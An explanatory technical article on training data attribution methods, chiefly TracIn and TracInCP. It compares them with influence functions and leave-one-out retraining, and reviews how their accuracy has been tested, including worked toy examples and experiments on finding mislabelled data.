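# TracIn and related methods: attributing a model's behaviour to training examples step by step, and what they miss about long-run effects

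## What is being asked when a model's behaviour is traced to a training example?

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples shape what a machine-learning model does. A researcher picks a behaviour of a finished model, such as its confidence that a photograph shows a zucchini, and calculates how much each training example helped or hurt. People use these numbers to find wrongly labelled data, choose what to train on and explain the model's mistakes. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the practice to statistical work on linear regression, where a single outlier can pull a fitted line arbitrarily far from the rest of the data.

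Neural networks make the problem harder because training one takes thousands or millions of small steps, each building on the last. One family of methods, which includes TracIn, scores an example based on the steps that used it.

### One step of training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which we write together as a vector $\theta$. The loss $\ell(\theta, z)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on an example $z$. The gradient $\nabla \ell(\theta, z)$ lists how fast the loss on $z$ rises as each parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers that loss.

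Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats that move many times. At step $t$ the training program takes a small group of examples, the minibatch $B_t$, averages their gradients, and shifts the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|} \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

Here $|B_t|$ is the number of examples in the minibatch, and $\eta_t$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Small image classifiers may train for hundreds of epochs, but large language models often train for just one, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out. Each example is then used in only one step. The sequence $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$, from the random starting values to the final model, is the run's trajectory. Engineers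 usually save the parameters periodically during the run, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. Most current models use AdamW, an optimizer that adds running averages and rescaling to this rule, but the basic ideas are easiest to state for plain SGD.

The query, $q$, is the example whose loss we want to explain. Papers often call it the test example, though it need not come from a test set and can even be a training example. An influence score measures how much a training example $z$ lowered or raised the loss on $q$, with a positive score meaning that $z$ lowered it.

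### Two questions

"How much did $z$ contribute to the loss on $q$?" can mean two different things.

Tracing a model's behaviour to a training example $z$ can mean asking either of two questions. One is how far the query loss fell, in the run that took place, at the steps that used $z$. Answering it means keeping the training set fixed and following the loss from step to step. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from this question with TracIn, which aims to divide the total change in query loss over training among the training examples. The other question is how the final model would differ if $z$ had been absent, which concerns a run that never happened. Most of the methods that Hammoudeh and Lowd survey try to answer this second question.

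The answers can differ even for a model with one parameter. Suppose the training set contains two identical examples, A and B, and that both examples and the query have the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5 and takes two steps, first on A and then on B. The step on A moves $\theta$ to 0.5, and the query loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The step on B moves $\theta$ to 0.75, and the loss falls to about 0.031. If we credit each example with the fall in query loss at its own step, A gets 0.375 and B gets about 0.094, a ratio of four to one.

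If we rerun training with A removed and its step left empty, B's step starts at 0 instead of 0.5. The slope there is steeper, so B moves $\theta$ twice as far as before, and the final loss is 0.125, which is 0.094 higher than with both copies. Removing B instead raises the final loss by the same amount. If training had continued until $\theta$ settled at 1, removing either copy would have made no difference, because the other alone would have brought $\theta$ to the same place. So A's contribution is 0.375, 0.094 or zero, and all three figures are calculated correctly.

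### Curvature and the Hessian

The gap between 0.375 and 0.094 arose because B's gradient depended on the parameter's value after A's step. The second derivative measures that dependence. On the curve $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ the slope is $\theta - 1$, so moving $\theta$ by 0.5 changes the slope by 0.5, and the second derivative is 1. On the more sharply curved $2(\theta-1)^2$ the same move changes the slope by 2, and the second derivative is 4. If the losses had been straight lines, their slopes would have been constant, so A's presence would have made no difference to B's step, and the historical and counterfactual answers would have agreed.

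With many parameters, moving any one of them can change the slope along every other. The Hessian $H$ is the square matrix that records all of these rates of change, with one row and one column per parameter. Multiplying it by a small shift $\delta$ in the parameters gives, approximately, the resulting change in the gradient:

$$\nabla \ell(\theta + \delta) \approx \nabla \ell(\theta) + H\delta$$

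A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so nobody writes it out for a large model. The product $H\delta$ for a single $\delta$, however, takes only about as much computation as a gradient, and practical methods rely heavily on such products.

### Leaving an example out

The oldest way to make the counterfactual question exact is to delete the example, train again and compare. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on $q$ is

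$$\mathrm{LOO}(z, q) = \ell(\theta^{-z}, q) - \ell(\theta_T, q)$$

where $\theta^{-z}$ stands for the final parameters of a model trained without $z$. If the loss on $q$ goes up when $z$ is missing, then $z$ was helping, and the effect is positive. Papers differ on the sign, sometimes within a single paper: Wang and colleagues subtract one way round in their introduction and the other way round in their main definition.

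The obvious problem is the amount of computation, since a training set of $n$ examples requires $n + 1$ training runs. The results are also noisy. Two runs on identical data, with different starting values and a different order of minibatches, can produce models that disagree noticeably about a given query, and the effect of one example among thousands may be far smaller than that disagreement. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise, but slowly. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many.

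Holding everything else fixed removes most of this noise. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, defined a counterfactual run that starts from the same parameters and takes the same minibatches in the same order, with one example missing wherever it would have appeared. They kept the divisor $|B_t|$ unchanged, so that the other examples in the batch do not gain weight from the absence. Wang and colleagues narrowed the idea to a single appearance and named it trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO). Drop $z$ from step $s$ only:

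$$\theta'_{s+1} = \theta_s - \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|} \sum_{z_i \in B_s,\ z_i \neq z} \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z_i)$$

Then carry on to step $T$ with the recorded minibatches and learning rates. The effect is the difference in final query loss:

$$\mathrm{TSLOO}_s(z, q) = \ell(\theta'_T, q) - \ell(\theta_T, q)$$

"Replayed as it was" means that the data and settings stay the same. The program must still compute the gradients afresh at every later step, because the parameters have changed. In the toy run above, the figure of 0.094 for A is a TSLOO. An example that appears in ten epochs has ten TSLOO values, which can differ widely. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses TSLOO as the ground truth for methods that follow a run step by step. TSLOO is precise, but it describes only one run, and the same example may have a different effect in another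 run on the same data with the batches shuffled.

Before any of this work on trajectories, the standard way to avoid retraining was the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought from robust statistics into deep learning. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss, and give $z$ a tiny amount of extra weight in that average. The minimum shifts slightly. How far it shifts depends on the gradient of $z$, which pushes, and on the curvature of the total loss, which resists. Removing $z$ altogether amounts to taking away a weight of $1/n$, and the estimated effect on the query is

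$$\mathrm{IF}(z, q) = \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z)$$

with $H$ the Hessian of the average training loss at $\hat\theta$. (Koh and Liang's own formula has the opposite sign, since it gives the effect of adding weight.) The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that it curves upward in every direction there, and that training has reached it. Neural networks generally violate these assumptions. There is also a limitation that no amount of extra training would cure: every term in the formula refers to the final parameters, so nothing in it depends on when $z$ appeared. Two identical examples, one seen in the first minute of training and the other in the last, get identical scores. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, describe the awkward case of a model trained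 on one dataset and then on another. Applied to the pooled data, the formula treats the final model as optimal for both, though it may well have forgotten part of the first.

### How researchers check the scores

The direct check is to compute the true effects for a manageable number of examples and compare them with the predictions. Koh and Liang did this for logistic regression, where the assumptions hold, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one misclassified digit, predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They then tried a small convolutional network of 2,616 parameters that had not converged, and reported a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. This is weak evidence about training from scratch, because the "retrained" networks started from the already trained parameters and ran for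 another 30,000 steps. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) give another reason for caution in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*: the points in the published plot form two clusters, within which predicted and actual changes hardly correlate.

Many later checks use rank correlation, which compares only the order of two lists. Spearman's version is 1 if the estimated scores put the examples in exactly the true order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. Deng and colleagues use it to compare estimates with TSLOO values from actual replayed runs. Hara and colleagues used a related measure, Kendall's tau, and kept their training sets to 200 examples so that they could rerun SGD without each one in turn. Ranking is enough for someone who wants the hundred most harmful examples. But rank correlation ignores the size of the scores, so a method whose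 scores are all ten times too large would still get a correlation of 1.

For bigger models the usual yardstick is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TRAK*. It tests predictions about whole subsets of the data, where effects are large enough to stand out from the noise. The recipe runs as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each holding the same fraction of the examples.
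2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples it contains. With positive scores for helpful examples, a higher sum predicts a lower loss, so reverse its sign.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses across the subsets, then average over many queries.

Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 models suffice. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and trained on each one 5 to 100 times, averaging the results to reduce the effect of randomness in training. Scores therefore do well on LDS when they predict what retraining does on average, and a score that described one particular run perfectly could still do badly.

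Adding up scores also assumes that the examples' effects are additive. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite evidence that a coherent group of related examples often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. The toy run is an extreme case. At convergence, removing either copy has no effect, but removing both leaves $\theta$ at zero. Random subsets will rarely leave out the whole of such a group, so a method can probably get a good LDS and still be badly wrong about the group's effect.

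The checks that need the least compute avoid retraining and use a proxy task with a known answer, most often finding wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam-classification training set of 4,147 emails, then ranked every email by self-influence, which is its influence score when it is also the query. A mislabelled email tends to rank near the top because few other examples push the model towards the same wrong answer. A simulated inspector who worked down that list repaired the data faster than one who checked emails at random or started with those of highest training loss.

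Success at a task such as finding mislabelled examples does not show that a method's scores predict the effect of removing an example. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce a comparison on mislabelled MNIST digits in which one method approximated the influence function using ten computed directions of strong curvature, while another used ten random directions and ignored curvature. The random version found the wrong labels more reliably, with an average precision of 87.7 against 84.0. Mucsányi and colleagues still argue that if the aim is to clean a dataset, one should measure cleaning directly, and that agreement with retraining is only a step towards that aim. Park and colleagues are more wary of proxy tasks, because results on one may depend too much on its details to carry over to another. Results with language models support this concern to some extent. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for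 selecting data, filtering toxic or biased text and tracing facts to their sources, no attribution method did best on every task, and simple baselines that involve no attribution were sometimes good enough.

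## How does TracIn add up an example's effect over training?

TracIn answers the historical question, about the run that took place. It starts as bookkeeping. Suppose each training step uses a single example, and someone measures the query loss before and after every step. Pruthi and colleagues credit each fall in that loss to the example the step used, and count a rise as a negative fall. The idealised score of $z$ is the total over all the steps that used it:

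$$\mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z, q) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[\ell(\theta_t, q) - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, q)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the example used at step $t$. If we add the scores of all $n$ training examples, every step counts exactly once, so the sum is $(\ell_0 - \ell_1) + (\ell_1 - \ell_2) + \dots$, where $\ell_t$ is short for the query loss at step $t$. Every loss except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. This is the summation lemma:

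$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z_i, q) = \ell(\theta_0, q) - \ell(\theta_T, q)$$

Pruthi and colleagues took the idea from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which recovers the difference between a function's values at two points by adding up its slopes between them. The lemma that the scores sum to the total fall in loss needs no assumption about small steps, the shape of the loss or convergence. But it fixes only the sum, so one example can score more than the total fall if others have negative scores. Each score also covers only the change in loss during the example's own steps, and leaves out how those steps affect later ones.

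Tracking the loss this way is rarely possible in real training, because it requires knowing the query in advance and evaluating its loss at every step. Most training also uses minibatches, so many examples could have contributed to a single fall in loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that dividing the fall equally among them would give an example that pushed the loss up the same credit as one that pushed it down.

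### From a fall in loss to a dot product

Pruthi and colleagues get round the minibatch problem with an approximation. If a step is small, the query loss changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved:

$$\ell(\theta_{t+1}, q) \approx \ell(\theta_t, q) + \nabla \ell(\theta_t, q) \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$$

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in broadly opposite directions and zero when they are at right angles. In SGD with one example per step, the parameters move by $-\eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_t)$. Putting that into the approximation and rearranging gives the fall in query loss:

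$$\ell(\theta_t, q) - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, q) \approx \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, q) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_t)$$

So a step on $z$ helps the query to the extent that the two examples want the parameters to move the same way. Summing over the steps that used $z$ gives TracIn proper:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, q) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

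The extension to minibatches is now easy. With $b$ examples in the batch, the step follows the average of their gradients, and the dot product of the query's gradient with an average is the average of the separate dot products. Each example therefore has a term of its own, and its score is

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, q) = \frac{1}{b} \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, q) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

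An example that hurt the query now gets a negative share even if the batch as a whole helped.

The Shapley value, from game theory, provides an independent argument for splitting the credit this way. It credits each member of a team with the average of what they add to every possible smaller team. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the examples in a batch. Under the straight-line approximation, an example adds the same amount whichever others are present, so its Shapley value is its own dot-product term. (The paper measures the change in loss instead of the fall, so helpful examples get negative values.) The Shapley argument supports the split within a step, given the approximation, but it doesn't show whether adding up steps is the right way to measure an example's effect on the finished model.

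### A run of four steps

We can check the approximation by hand by extending the earlier one-parameter run from two identical examples to four. The loss is still $\tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$ and the learning rate 0.5, so every step covers half the remaining distance to 1. The example and the query have the same gradient, $\theta - 1$, so the first-order score of a step is the learning rate times the squared gradient, $0.5(\theta - 1)^2$.

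| Step | $\theta$ before | $\theta$ after | Gradient at the start | Actual fall in query loss | First-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.0938 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.875 | −0.25 | 0.0234 | 0.0313 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.9375 | −0.125 | 0.0059 | 0.0078 |
| Total | | | | 0.498 | 0.664 |

The actual decreases in query loss add up to the total decrease, from 0.5 to about 0.002, as the summation lemma requires. The first-order scores don't satisfy the lemma because they add up to 0.664, which is more than the initial loss.

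The first-order score is inaccurate here because the steps are large and it assumes that the slope at the start of a step stays the same throughout. In the first step the slope is −1 at the start but only −0.5 at the end, because the curve flattens towards its minimum. Using the average slope, −0.75, gives the correct figure of 0.5 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.375. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of averaging to decompose a classifier's output exactly. They keep the training example's gradient fixed during each step, since the step followed that one direction, and average the query's gradient over the points between the step's start and end.

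The other remedy is to add the next term of the expansion, which involves the Hessian $H_q$ of the query loss. For a step on a single example, this subtracts $\tfrac12 \eta_t^2\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)^{\top} H_q\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$ from the first-order score. In step 1 the correction is 0.125, which again lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.375. The match is exact only because the loss is a parabola. Wang, Mittal and colleagues derived the version for minibatches, in which the correction for one example depends on the gradients of all the others in the batch. If a batch contains several copies of an example, the correction lowers the score of each copy.

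In the four-step run, every first-order score is too high by a third, so the ranking is correct but the total is wrong. A smaller learning rate shrinks the error. With 40 steps at a rate of 0.05, the scores add up to 0.504 against an actual fall of 0.492, an excess of less than 3%. A larger rate increases the error. At a rate of 3, the first step would take $\theta$ from 0 to 3 and raise the query loss from 0.5 to 2, yet the first-order score would be +3, indicating a fall of 3. In a real network, the curvature differs between steps and between directions, so no single factor can correct the scores.

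As the steps shrink to zero, the error vanishes and the sum becomes an integral. Pedro Domingos derived a formula of this kind in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). It expresses a model's output as its initial output plus a contribution from each training example. Each contribution depends on the dot product of the two gradients, accumulated along the training path. In *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026), Guo, He and Morel derived the leading correction for steps of ordinary size. This correction is proportional to the learning rate and weights the dot product by the Hessian of the training loss.

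Order matters even more than it did with two copies. By either measure, the first example now scores 64 times as much as the last, because it came when the model had the most left to learn. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that in practice the idealised scores of identical examples can differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Checkpoints in place of the full run

To compute TracIn exactly, one needs the parameters at every step that used $z$, which means either storing them all or replaying the run. Pruthi and colleagues' practical version, TracInCP, makes do with the checkpoints that engineers save anyway. Let there be $k$ of them, at steps $t_1, \dots, t_k$. The derivation makes two assumptions: between one checkpoint and the next, training visits each example exactly once, and the learning rate stays constant at $\eta_i$. The visit itself happened somewhere in the interval, at parameters that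 nobody saved, so TracInCP substitutes those of the first checkpoint after it:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, q)$$

The factor $1/b$ has gone, which makes no difference to the ranking if all batches are the same size.

The formula no longer depends on which batch contained $z$, so identical examples get identical scores. Pruthi and colleagues consider this, in a sense, an improvement on the idealised score, because the order of the examples would change in another run. Hammoudeh and Lowd agree that TracInCP comes closer to an example's average influence over runs. However, TracInCP cannot be used to measure the effect of a particular training step on an example. Finding out whether an example mattered more because it came early requires the step-by-step version.

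A checkpoint can also poorly represent the steps before it. Suppose the only checkpoint in the four-step run is saved at the end, after each example has been used once. The gradient there is −0.0625, so each example scores about 0.002 and the total is 0.008, although the loss actually fell by 0.498. A single checkpoint saved after the first step would have given each example 0.125 and a total of 0.5, which is close to the actual fall only by luck. Pruthi and colleagues therefore advise taking checkpoints from the parts of training where the loss falls steadily, and more of them where it falls fastest. They avoid the beginning, where the loss fluctuates, and the period after convergence, when the gradients are tiny.

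Current practice does not strictly follow the two assumptions. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with four billion parameters and ran TracIn on eight evenly spaced checkpoints. In one typical setting, they trained the model on 500 documents 20 times each, or two and a half times between checkpoints, while the learning rate rose and then fell. They weighted each checkpoint by its learning rate times the number of steps it represented. This is a sensible correction, but it still treats the gradients as constant over each eighth of the run.

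Their model also trained with AdamW, for which the derivation does not strictly hold, because the parameters do not move by $-\eta_t$ times the current gradient. Pruthi and colleagues say that one should then change the formula for the step, but they expect the checkpoint version to keep the same form. By contrast, Hammoudeh and Lowd think that following such optimizers closely would require substantial changes and make TracIn much less simple. Most users keep the plain dot product, so their scores describe what an SGD step would have done at those checkpoints.

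Pruthi and colleagues point out that TracInCP can be read as estimating how much an example would have changed the query loss if training had visited it at each checkpoint. This makes it possible to score an example that was never in the training set. Since such an example had no part in producing the checkpoints, a positive score means only that a step on it would have reduced the query loss.

### Proponents, opponents and self-influence

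Pruthi and colleagues call a training example with a positive score a proponent of the query, and one with a negative score an opponent. They prefer these words to "helpful" and "harmful" because the query may have the wrong label, and an example that lowers the loss on a wrong label doesn't help the model. Liu and Pruthi (2021), in *TracIn*, a post on Google's research blog, illustrate the terms with a photograph of a zucchini in a seatbelt. Other images of zucchinis are proponents, and images labelled "seatbelt" are opponents. An image labelled "sunglasses" that also shows a seatbelt is a proponent too, because it teaches the model that an image with a visible seatbelt can have a different label.

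Opponents are often more informative than proponents. For an encyclopedia entry on Manuel Azaña, a president of the Second Spanish Republic, a text classifier's top opponents were entries labelled "artist", including a Renaissance poet and an American pop singer who were both also politicians. A developer could conclude that the training data doesn't clearly separate the two occupations. At Google, the top opponent for the voice command "disable my alarm" was "disable my timer", spoken while an alarm was active. Liu and Pruthi took this as a sign that people mix up the two words.

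Self-influence takes a simple form in TracInCP. The dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so the score can never be negative:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \|\nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z)\|^2$$

The self-influence of an example $z$ is large when the model still has much to correct about $z$ at many checkpoints. This happens with mislabelled examples and with rare, correctly labelled ones that the rest of the data does not cover. A person has to inspect the example to tell which kind it is, because the score can be high for both.

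Gradient length affects ordinary scores too. An example that the model gets badly wrong has a long gradient and can come out as a strong proponent or opponent of many unrelated queries. For this reason, Pruthi and colleagues removed misclassified training examples from their lists. Liu and Pruthi, who use TracIn to group similar images, instead scale every gradient to length one. The scores then measure only how closely the gradients' directions agree, and are no longer shares of a fall in loss.

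A query without a label has no loss, but one can use the gradient of the model's prediction score in place of the loss gradient. The sign then needs care, because a positive result means that the training example lowered the score. Published formulas also differ in sign. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) writes TracIn with a minus sign in front, even though two of the method's inventors co-wrote the paper.

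### Making the sum affordable

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that TracIn avoids the matrix inversion that influence functions require. TracIn still needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Several techniques reduce this computation.

The most common way to reduce TracIn's computation is to use only the gradients of the network's last layer. This shrinks a gradient from millions of entries to a few thousand per class, and the program doesn't have to trace the loss back through the earlier layers. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a lightweight version that uses three checkpoints, chosen where the validation loss dropped substantially, and saves the last-layer gradients of all training examples for reuse.

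Yeh and colleagues argue that the last layer is a poor choice for language. Many examples share the features it takes as input, so their gradients change the same parameters, often in opposite directions. These changes largely cancel in the actual update, but each counts in full toward its own example's score. Bias parameters, constants that a layer adds regardless of its input, show this clearly. In a small news classifier, the 102 bias parameters received more total gradient than the roughly 21,000 weights, although training moved them only about a sixth as far. Yeh and colleagues recommend leaving out the biases and using the first layer, which converts words into vectors. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, found that the amount of cancellation did not reliably indicate which layer would work, and that middle layers did better. But they were filtering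 noisy data for models of up to seven billion parameters, while Yeh and colleagues were explaining individual predictions of smaller models, so both may be right about their own task, and no general rule for choosing the layer has emerged.

Random projection keeps all the layers but compresses the gradients. Take a matrix $G$ with $d$ rows and one column per parameter, where $d$ is far smaller than the number of parameters, and fill it with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Multiplying a gradient by $G$ produces a sketch with only $d$ entries. For any two gradients $u$ and $v$, the dot product of the sketches is right on average:

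$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Gu) \cdot (Gv)\big] = u \cdot v$$

A larger $d$ makes the individual estimates less noisy. Training examples and queries must use the same $G$, and the stored sketches then work for any number of queries.

Compressing the gradients mainly saves storage. Yu and colleagues worked with gradients of 129.9 million entries, one for each parameter that their fine-tuning added to the model, and compressed them about a thousandfold. This cut the time to score 500 documents against 200 queries on one A100 graphics processor only from 3.2 hours to 2.7, because the program still had to compute each full gradient before compressing it. With 5,000 documents, the full-gradient version took 28 hours.

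The third device exploits the structure of a fully connected layer, which multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get an output $y = Wx$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $g x^{\top}$, a matrix in which every row is a multiple of the same vector. Mathematicians say that such a matrix has rank one. The dot product of two of them splits into two much smaller dot products:

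$$(g_z x_z^{\top}) \cdot (g_q x_q^{\top}) = (g_z \cdot g_q)\,(x_z \cdot x_q)$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about two thousand multiplications instead of a million. It also shows that the score is the product of two similarities, one between the layer's inputs for the two examples and one between the corrections each example would make to the layer's outputs. In a language model, a document's gradient is a sum of products of inputs and corrections, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the saving is smaller.

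On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, Pruthi and colleagues used three checkpoints and only the last layer's gradients, which they projected down to 1,472 numbers. To find the top proponents quickly, they suggest joining an example's gradients from all the checkpoints into one vector and searching these vectors with standard nearest-neighbour software.

### What to record, and what can wait

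Step-by-step TracIn requires saving the parameters before every step, the contents of every batch and the learning rates. Storing the parameters soon becomes impractical. In the fine-tuning runs of Yu and colleagues, which lasted about 1,000 steps, the trained parameters alone would fill roughly 260 gigabytes at two bytes per number, compared with about 2 gigabytes for eight checkpoints. The training program can instead save the starting parameters, the batches and the source of any randomness, and replay the run later, which takes less storage but more computing time.

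TracInCP needs only the saved checkpoints, their learning rates and the training data, not a record of the batches. Developers can do everything else after training, including choosing the query. If they notice a strange output months later, they can compute the query's gradient at each checkpoint and compare it with the training examples' gradients.

If the query is known before training starts, no parameters need to be saved. Wang, Mittal and colleagues add the query to each batch and get the dot products from the calculation that training already does. They use the rank-one shortcut to avoid forming a separate gradient for each example, and they leave the query's own gradient out of the update. When they trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, this took almost no longer than ordinary training, but including the second-order correction roughly doubled the time. The method gives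 a score each time training uses an example, but a new query requires training again or using checkpoints.

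## How accurate are TracIn's shortcuts, and what did its tests show?

In practice, TracIn replaces the exact fall in loss with a dot product, the whole run with a few checkpoints and, often, the whole network with a single layer. Pruthi and colleagues tested the first two shortcuts on an MNIST digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, which was small enough for them to compute a score at every training step.

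### Predicting a single step

One TracIn experiment compared the actual change in loss with the change that the first-order formula predicts for the batch, for each update and each of 100 random test digits. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, was 0.978, so the formula predicted each step's effect on the loss well in that run.

The correlation doesn't show how large the errors were, because any upward-sloping line gives a perfect correlation. In the four-step run above, every first-order score was a third too high, yet the correlation would have been exactly 1. Pruthi and colleagues also chose lower learning rates and larger batches for their MNIST experiments, because the model sometimes failed to converge and the influence scores were noisy. These settings probably helped, since a straight-line approximation is more accurate over small steps.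 They also compared whole batches, which can't show whether the formula divides the credit correctly among the examples in a batch.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested the approximation using logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, where they could compute the true result of a step of any size. When the query was a loss, the predicted ranking of training examples agreed less with the true ranking as the step grew. The rankings stayed close when the query was a logit (the raw score a model gives a class before turning scores into probabilities), because in logistic regression a logit is a linear function of the parameters.

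### Choosing checkpoints

Pruthi and colleagues tested the checkpoint shortcut by computing TracInCP from different sets of checkpoints and correlating the results with the step-by-step scores. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with those scores than the final one did. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, and checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast did better than the same number spaced evenly. As in the four-step run, a late checkpoint comes from a part of training that contributed little to the full sum.

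The choice of checkpoint also affects which examples rank highly. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, Pruthi and colleagues ranked images by self-influence at single checkpoints and counted the wrongly labelled ones near the top. They found more deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more trucks at the 150th, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. When filtering noisy text data, Vitel and Chhabra found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss worked better than the final one.

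### Finding wrong labels on CIFAR-10

The main evidence for TracIn in the original paper is a search for wrong labels. Pruthi and colleagues first trained ResNet-56, an image classifier, on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. They then replaced the labels of 10% of the images with the wrong class to which this model gave the highest probability, so the errors were plausible rather than random. A new network trained on the altered data classified 87.0% of test images correctly, down from 93.4%. It fitted 99.6% of its training labels, so it had learned nearly all of the wrong ones.

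The TracIn researchers ranked the training images by self-influence, using TracInCP with last-layer gradients from every 30th checkpoint. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the changed labels, compared with the 20% expected from a random order. The influence function, also restricted to the last layer, and representer points each found less than 50%. Representer points explains a prediction by comparing the last layer's inputs for the query and for each training example. Correcting the labels that TracInCP found also raised test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other two methods. TracIn also did better than both on MNIST, where the step-by-step version found wrong labels only slightly faster than TracInCP.

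Both rival methods use only the final model, which by then fits most of the wrong labels. TracInCP includes checkpoints from before the network had learned those labels, which probably explains some of its lead. The test seems fairly insensitive to the exact weights in the sum, since weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results even though the learning rate had dropped a thousandfold during the run.

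Neither the one-step check nor the wrong-label test measures an example's effect on the final model. The one-step check compares losses immediately before and after an update. Later updates may undo or amplify the change, so even perfect one-step scores can predict the effect after further training poorly. In logistic regression experiments by Li, Zhao and colleagues, the exact effect of one extra training step on an example was almost uncorrelated with the estimated effect of giving that example slightly more weight and retraining to convergence.

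The wrong-label test ranks examples by self-influence, which is an example's gradient multiplied by itself, so it never compares two different examples. It shows that the score picks out examples that are hard for the model to fit. Retraining on the corrected labels measures how useful the cleaning was, which depends on how many errors the ranking found, not on whether each score matched its example's effect.

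### Wrong labels as evidence

In *Traceprop*, Nautiyal (2026) compared self-influence with simpler ways of finding wrong labels. The Traceprop tool saves compressed gradients during training to avoid recomputing them in a separate pass. It lengthened fine-tuning by 2.6% for a language model with 1 billion parameters and by 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. Nautiyal scored each method's ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen correct one.

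| Ranking | AUC for wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Self-influence | 0.7948 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.7948 |
| Self-influence with a correction for curvature | 0.7805 |
| Loss | 0.7045 |
| Random order | 0.4861 |

The top two figures must be equal because self-influence depends only on gradient length. TracInCP's success on CIFAR-10 therefore shows that gradient length during training is a good indicator of a wrong label, but not that TracIn can trace a prediction to the examples that caused it.

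The benchmark library *dattri* (2024) shows that a method can be good at finding wrong labels but poor at predicting the effect of leaving out one training example. Its developers trained a small network on 5,000 MNIST images, then retrained it 5,000 times, leaving out a different image each time. None of the attribution methods they tested predicted these leave-one-out effects well, yet some found wrong labels in the same setting with an AUC close to 1. Noise in the leave-one-out effects may partly explain the poor predictions. With a larger network, ResNet-9, and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, only TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, found wrong labels better than chance.

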